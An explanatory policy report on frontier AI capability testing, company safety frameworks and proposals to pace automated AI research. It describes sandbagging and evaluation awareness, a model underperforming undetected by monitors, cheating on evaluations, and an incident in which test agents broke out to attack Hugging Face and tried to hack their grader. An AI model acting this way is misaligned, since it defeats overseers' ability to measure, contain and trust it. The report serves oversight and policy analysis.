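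Testers can run the model at its highest effort setting, add tools, allow repeated attempts and fine-tune it for the task, as OpenAI did for biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI's result is good evidence about what attackers could do in August 2025, because few of them had training methods as good as OpenAI's. It's weaker evidence about attackers a few years later, who will have better methods and can still use the released weights. If a model stays on the developer's machines, the developer can repeat the tests when methods improve and tighten access if the results change.

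Better elicitation is expensive, so someone has to decide when to stop. If a law only requires a company to test its models, that decision falls to the company, which benefits from a low score. The law could instead specify a minimum effort, such as the tools and number of attempts allowed, or require the tester to match what a well-funded attacker could do.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers normally assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. That assumption becomes less safe as models get better at recognizing tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. In November 2026 METR published a study that used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types apart. They often noticed that the environment looked fake or that a task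 was a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave.

A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so on a test of cyberattack skills, its score could fall below a threshold that its real ability exceeds. The related worry about alignment tests is that a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had another AI review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR could trust what it was seeing. METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review did find many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore show where test results understate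 or overstate the model's capability, at least when the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answers.

That condition is getting harder to rely on. Kaplan acknowledges that more capable base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Models may also learn to control what they write. After METR fine-tuned four models on only a small number of examples of following instructions about their reasoning, their success at controlling it on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low.

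Testers could remove the clues METR identified in its study, for example by building tests from records of real use. They could also fine-tune a model to succeed at the tested task, which should make it harder for the model to keep hiding an ability. Neither remedy has much evidence yet. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to imitate attackers, not to check for sandbagging, and more realistic tests may work only until models learn to detect subtler clues. OpenAI expects evaluation awareness to increase further as perplexity falls.

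### Which measures suit which job

Perplexity is a reasonable early trigger because a developer can track it during pretraining and start preparing tests before the model is finished. It needs to be paired with a measure that covers post-training, such as an ECI score, which would have flagged o3 for more thorough testing when its perplexity did not. A time horizon could also be a trigger if the threshold were well within the range of the available tasks. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 was above 4 hours, so it would have clearly passed a 4-hour threshold, but it would have been unclear whether it passed a 10-hour one.

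Dangerous-capability tests are the strongest candidate for a limit, since passing one is direct evidence of the ability the regulator wants to restrict. Such a limit could block a model's release or internal use but not its creation. Because failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, the regulator should set the limit somewhat below the ability it fears. An ECI limit would block models for being good at harmless things. Perplexity is a poor limit on its own, given the case of GPT-4.5 and o3 and the incentive to manipulate it. OpenAI's proposal for common limits would combine it with other measurements.

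Uplift studies are mostly too slow to be triggers, but they work well as outcome measures because they show whether the cheaper tests still track real danger. Growth in the time horizon is a more useful outcome measure than any single estimate, because errors in individual scores matter less across many models. Outsiders can do much of this work themselves on public models, but for models still inside a company, they depend on what the company lets them publish. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found faster progress there, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

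## Turning capability levels into duties

A test result doesn't require anyone to act unless a rule attaches a duty to it. Such a rule has five parts: a description of the relevant capability, a test for it, a margin for error, a duty that begins when a model reaches the threshold, and someone who decides whether it has. AI companies wrote the first such rules for themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls these company frameworks a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe.

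### How a threshold works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, shows how much detail a description needs. One of its thresholds concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field. Footnotes specify the team (for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes), the harm (at least comparable to COVID-19) and the comparison (for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023). Without a fixed year, a developer could compare each model only with the previous one, and many small increases in danger could add up without any crossing the threshold.

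Anthropic used to name its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced this practice with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves outsiders without a fixed score to check.

The margin for error has to cover both weak tests and progress between rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate the current policy uses as an example, that buffer lasts about 10 months, or about 5 if progress doubles in speed. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed.

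The last two parts are the duty and who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose (marginal risk), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must also approve.

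### Three company frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement (each with a High and a Critical level) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, more tentatively |
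| Margin for error | Argued case by case | Scores on automated tests that prompt a deeper investigation | An "alert threshold" meant to give warning before the next round of tests |
| Main duty | Regular risk reports and a list of planned safeguards | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A safety case before release, and stronger security for the weights |
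| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| If rivals don't comply | Sets out stricter safeguards for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt them alone | May relax its safeguards, under certain conditions | Presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

All three frameworks use capability mainly as a trigger, so a company that crosses a threshold can continue if it judges its safeguards good enough. OpenAI's 2025 text came closest to setting a limit, because it required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

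The companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks, so even expert hacking ability wouldn't trigger a cyber-specific requirement. In practice Anthropic was more careful than its policy required. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, according to a reply from Dario Amodei reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Outsiders can't hold a company to this kind of caution unless it has promised it.

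### OpenAI's "Critical" model

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A rule that required proof of that capability would have let the company spend weeks on more tests before acting.

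On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the finding and a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions at first, and that wider access for defensive work would follow.

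The model went on general release as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had isolated its internal work on the model more strictly, encrypted the copies it saves during training, and begun monitoring everything such models do, including their written reasoning. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. For the public version, it strengthened defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and monitored all use that involves tools.

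The "Critical" rating still allowed release. In response to it, OpenAI added protection, paused some reinforcement learning and restricted access to some functions, then released the model broadly. This pause was narrower than the halt to development in the 2025 text, and OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were sufficient. They may well have been, but the framework gave nobody outside the company the power to challenge that judgment.

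OpenAI also reported that when testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. That makes a low score from a later model less reassuring.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to assess because it concerns the speed of progress as well as a model's ability. Either of two developments would meet it. The first is that the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles compared with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. For the second to count, automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

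Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, threefold from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. A doubled pace would therefore multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace, because they might still have to wait for chips.

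Anthropic announced its decision in its public share offering documents. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of them. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the 2 November version, it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the 10 November version, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the assessment covered only that model, while the 10 November statement concerned a trend.

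Measurements alone could not have settled the matter. thezvi quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with the threshold of 2 well inside the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. There was a similar dispute about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed it. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

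Benchmarks confirm the acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so Anthropic could act earlier by using expectations. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted forecasts from METR's published assessment.

The threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. At this level, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its risk reports must cover this work, and at least one disinterested outside party must review them. Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the security projects, and Anthropic's *Frontier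 Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early. After the November announcement, the company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company was also considering changing the policy to keep humans in control of model development.

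### What METR made of the risk report

Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review that shows how much of the company's safety case depended on the limits of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely because the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, severe misalignment throughout a model would probably have been noticed, and safeguards would probably contain lesser kinds.

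In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

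The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's safety case may at first rely heavily on what models can't do, but will later need internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive. For automated research, the policy recommends very high standards of evidence, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the risk analysis and might manipulate it. If METR is right, Anthropic was expecting to reach the automated research level while a safety case of the later kind was still far from ready.

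### Capability in public law

When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, it considers seven criteria from an annex to the AI Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is and how easily it learns new tasks
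- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex sets no capability threshold and no weights for the seven criteria, so a developer can't be sure in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, tells developers how they can comply once the systemic-risk duties apply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and leave a safety margin. They must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore requires signatories to address risks that their own policies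 might leave without a threshold, as Anthropic's does for cyberattacks, but each company still chooses where its tiers begin.

California leaves more to the company by letting it choose its own capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must publish a plan explaining how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own plan. A company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

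This gives a developer a reason to promise little in the plan the law enforces. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, complains that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei says the separation is necessary for flexibility. The FRONTIER Act would also require risk plans, but its outside audits and assessments would make an empty plan easier to expose.

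### Vague thresholds and changing promises

Critics say capability thresholds are too vague to enforce, and Anthropic's experience supports this criticism. The company says its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it reworded the threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July change addressed cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 14, then AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, because steady progress may simply continue.

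The clarification is reasonable, but it took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. A company that both rewrites a threshold and decides whether it has crossed that threshold will attract suspicion even when its reasons are good. More precise wording wouldn't remove the problem, since a fixed benchmark score can go out of date within months. A government could set the parts that don't need frequent revision, such as the harm, the comparison year and the minimum testing effort, and let an independent body update the tests.

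Companies can also change the duty. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

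In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but it published a sabotage risk report anyway because a crossing had become difficult to rule out. In November it declared a threshold met before any current model had clearly met it. OpenAI announced the possibility of a Critical rating within a day. Both companies were open about their thresholds, but admitting to crossing one is much easier when the result is extra safeguards and reports than when it is an indefinite pause.

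Anthropic defends relaxing its promise by arguing that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. It still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building models that meet the research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to it.

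Another objection is that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company. Testing partly trained versions and acting on forecasts both help. OpenAI's 2025 framework also applies Critical safeguards during development, and Astra's first warning came before release. But a developer could still create a dangerous model.

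### Outside auditors and government thresholds

If the problem is that companies judge themselves, an obvious remedy is outside review, and METR's reviews show that this can work to some extent. METR contradicted Anthropic on important points, and the terms of review improved quickly. For the October review, which METR called relatively lightweight, METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November reviews, METR had extensive internal data and the right to say whether redactions affected its findings. In September Amodei had promised evaluators such as METR lasting access like that of employees.

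Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, but Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't make its findings worthless. METR called the risk report far from adequate, which a reviewer eager to please would be very unlikely to do.

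An auditor with no legal powers can report that a company crossed a threshold but can't make it do anything. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that third parties should govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. A threshold that a government sets and enforces would also bind careless rivals, at least within that government's territory, and no company could rewrite it alone, though companies would still try to influence it. According to Calvin, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei, who had publicly called for the government to have the power to block releases, conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft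 better.

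## Limiting how fast frontier models improve

A capability threshold requires a developer to add safeguards once a model becomes dangerous, but it doesn't limit how fast the developer can reach that point. If models improve faster than safeguards do, they will reach each threshold before the developer is ready. This is the basic argument for pacing, which slows the rate of improvement.

### Why pacing gained support

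In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They argued that companies were close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but they agreed on little beyond the statement. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

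In *An Alien Mind*, published that September, Pachocki expected progress at the current speed to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI mainly checked how its models behave by reading their written reasoning, but this method was becoming less reliable. Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

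Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed within a week and added a second reason, the Hugging Face incident. During an internal test of hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which they had concluded might hold the answers. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

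In his second essay, in November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and slower progress at the frontier. Anthropic had by then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic's share offering documents say that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

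The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

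METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast.

The estimate could be too high, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the figure came from quick polls and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. However, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little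 confidence in this.

METR's estimate measures how quickly the models improved, which makes it harder to dismiss than earlier warnings that some researchers had called hype. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but more code need not mean better models. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes critics who thought the increase showed only that AI was a helpful tool.

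### Capping training compute

The simplest way to slow improvement would be to cap the computation used in any one training run, perhaps raising the cap by a fixed multiple each year. Officials would check developers' reported figures against hardware records, but developers would have much more reason to cheat than they do under existing thresholds.

A cap on the size of training runs would miss much of the recent acceleration. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, effective compute triples four times a year instead of the usual two. Normally, one tripling comes from computation and one from algorithms. If computation still contributes only one, algorithms must contribute the other three. Freezing the size of training runs would leave those three, so progress would still be 1.5 times as fast as normal.

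Capping all the compute a company uses for development would do more, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. The strictest cap would be a pause, which Lifland and colleagues suggest as their simplest option. The government would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, so any large training run would be a clear violation. Companies might still stockpile training data for later, and engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until the government can put rules in place that allow training to resume.

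### Dividing up each company's compute

For the longer term, Lifland and colleagues propose that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. This leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. In their model, they assume that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share is about 10%. The shares take effect in the model once AI can fully automate software engineering. The team's median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

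The example company in Larsen and Dean's paper starts out spending 64% of its compute on capability research, so an effective share of 10% would reduce that research by a factor of 6.4. But if the share stayed at 10%, the research would grow with the company's total compute. If that compute tripled every year, capability research would be back to its original size in about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government regularly measure capabilities, with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares.

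The publication requirement solves an enforcement problem. Safety and capability research overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart, and the company would always know more about the work than the regulator. A company that has to publish everything it does with its safety compute has little reason to use it for capability research, because it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

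The drawback is that a company might keep its production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of around 5%, allow some exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the share to 25% if the arrangement worked.

Companies could also disguise research as customer service. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell it back to the company, or the company could train on records of its customers' use. Lifland and colleagues would ban both and give auditors inside companies the same access as privileged employees. They think harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough without auditors. A company could also train its models to do badly on the government's capability tests, to avoid stricter shares.

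### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Since most of the acceleration seems to come from AI itself, a government could restrict which models do AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own rule sets a 14-day wait and exempts safety work.

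The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast models are improving. The table shows how far the research models would trail the newest model, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent pace of 14 points a year and at twice that pace. These figures don't account for any slowdown caused by the rule itself.

| Waiting period | Points behind at 14 a year | Points behind at 28 a year |
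|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 21 |

Researchers would notice a lag of 21 points every day, since that is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o3, but they might hardly notice a lag of one point. Anthropic's 14 days still give people a little time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

Lifland and colleagues expect compute shares to add most of their time early, when models are less capable, and the nine-month rule to add relatively more of its time later. To see why, suppose AI development has three more stages, each of which would take people 18 months without AI. The newest models speed up research 1.5 times in the first stage, 3 times in the second and 9 times in the third. A compute rule halves the speed of research in every stage. An age rule makes researchers use the previous stage's models,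 which speed up research only 1.2 times in the first stage.

| Stage | No rule | Compute rule | Age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| Second | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Third | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The compute rule lengthens every stage by the same proportion, so it adds the most months to the first stage, which was already the longest. The age rule hardly matters while AI contributes little, but it removes most of the speed-up once AI is doing most of the work.

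Lifland and colleagues would rather have the extra time late, because mistakes are more dangerous then and researchers would have more capable AI to help with alignment. They think both rules add too much of that time early, compared with a well-run limit on risk. But an early slowdown has some advantages. It gives officials practice, and it avoids the danger that everyone waits for a milestone and then argues about whether it has arrived.

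The age rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more time to react. And if the sceptics are right that AI doesn't speed up research much, companies would lose hardly anything by using older models.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some trial and error, but there would be many borderline cases, such as a new model that fixes a bug in software used for both training and customer service. An exemption for safety work would create more. The law would also have to specify whether further training resets a model's age. If further training didn't reset it, a company could keep improving a nine-month-old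 model and go on using it.

### Agreeing on a perplexity limit

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree not to go beyond a certain capability level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had met a specific safety goal, such as finding a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. A developer can watch perplexity during pretraining and stop before reaching the limit. Outsiders could check the result by testing the model on text it had never seen.

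A perplexity limit would capture gains from better pretraining algorithms, which a cap on training compute misses. A METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, quoted by thezvi, therefore considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. But companies could get round the limit by putting more work into post-training or by making their models' perplexity seem worse than it is.

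Choosing the perplexity limits would also be difficult. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach, because nobody knows how much of a text is inherently unpredictable. OpenAI expects that as models approach that floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability. Nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear at a given perplexity, so the first limit would be largely a guess about where the danger begins.

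### Checking a speed limit from outside

All these limits depend on access to the companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the limits with the arms control treaties that Amodei takes as a model. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but didn't ban underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect.

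Embedded evaluators are a reasonable answer within one country. Bank supervisors have inside access to the banks they oversee, and Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. But companies have trade secrets to protect, and thezvi complains that they are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. The problem is much harder between countries, because a government can hide computers from inspectors. Lifland and colleagues think an international agreement would need better hardware for monitoring data centres, such as devices that record network traffic.

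### Weighing the delay

Delay does harm if AI is as useful as its developers expect. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so each year of delay could lead to many deaths. Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems and to invent defences against other dangers. Rules that move compute from research to customers reduce the harm somewhat, since existing models can spread faster, but those models can't find a cure that requires a better one.

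The economist Charles Jones put the trade-off into a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose that using AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year but carries a risk of human extinction of *δ* = 1% a year, and that society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as

*g*/*δ* > *v*(*c*)

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets this at 6 today. Since *g*/*δ* is 10, society should start. As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop.

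When that happens depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth diminish. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, *v*(*c*) reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefits diminish faster (a coefficient of 2 instead of 1 in the standard utility function), society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the risk were 2% a year, *g*/*δ* would be 5, and society shouldn't start.

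The yearly risk is fixed in the model, but supporters of pacing believe that going slower would reduce it. The model still shows how much the risk would have to fall. If slowing down halves both growth and the yearly risk, people face the same total risk on the way to any given level of wealth, and they get there later. Pacing is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly risk by a larger proportion than it reduces growth, which depends heavily on what developers do with the extra time.

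The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). They will all die eventually without better medicine, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest comparison, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. Launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

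That comparison treats the choice as now or never, but waiting can be worthwhile once Bostrom allows safety to improve over time. Roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so on his approach a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, pacing easily meets that threshold. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, which fits the AI Futures Project's preference for a late slowdown. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much less risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

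Neither calculation includes a competitor. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a laggard each choose whether to race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the last case, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut. This suggests that sharing evidence about AI incidents with China could matter more than Amodei's first essay implies, since the essay says much more about restricting chips.

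### Whether China would overtake

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on and take the lead. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese critics called it a "Cold War playbook".

But much of China's progress depends on America's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Chinese developers distil American models, reuse methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data after it gets cheaper. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers lose some of that advantage.

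The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese competitors, which the Institute for Progress calculates should be worth a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting as a whole closes slightly more than half.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a compute rule would shorten the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, each is worth a little over three months. Halving the compute that American companies put into research would therefore reduce their lead by about three months, and the 6.4-fold cut in the earlier example would reduce it by nearly nine. Nine months is more than the present gap of 6 to 7 months but less than the 13 to 14 months that China would trail without drafting, so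 whether American companies would stay ahead depends on how much Chinese progress slows in response. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on companies' compute or methods would use up a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

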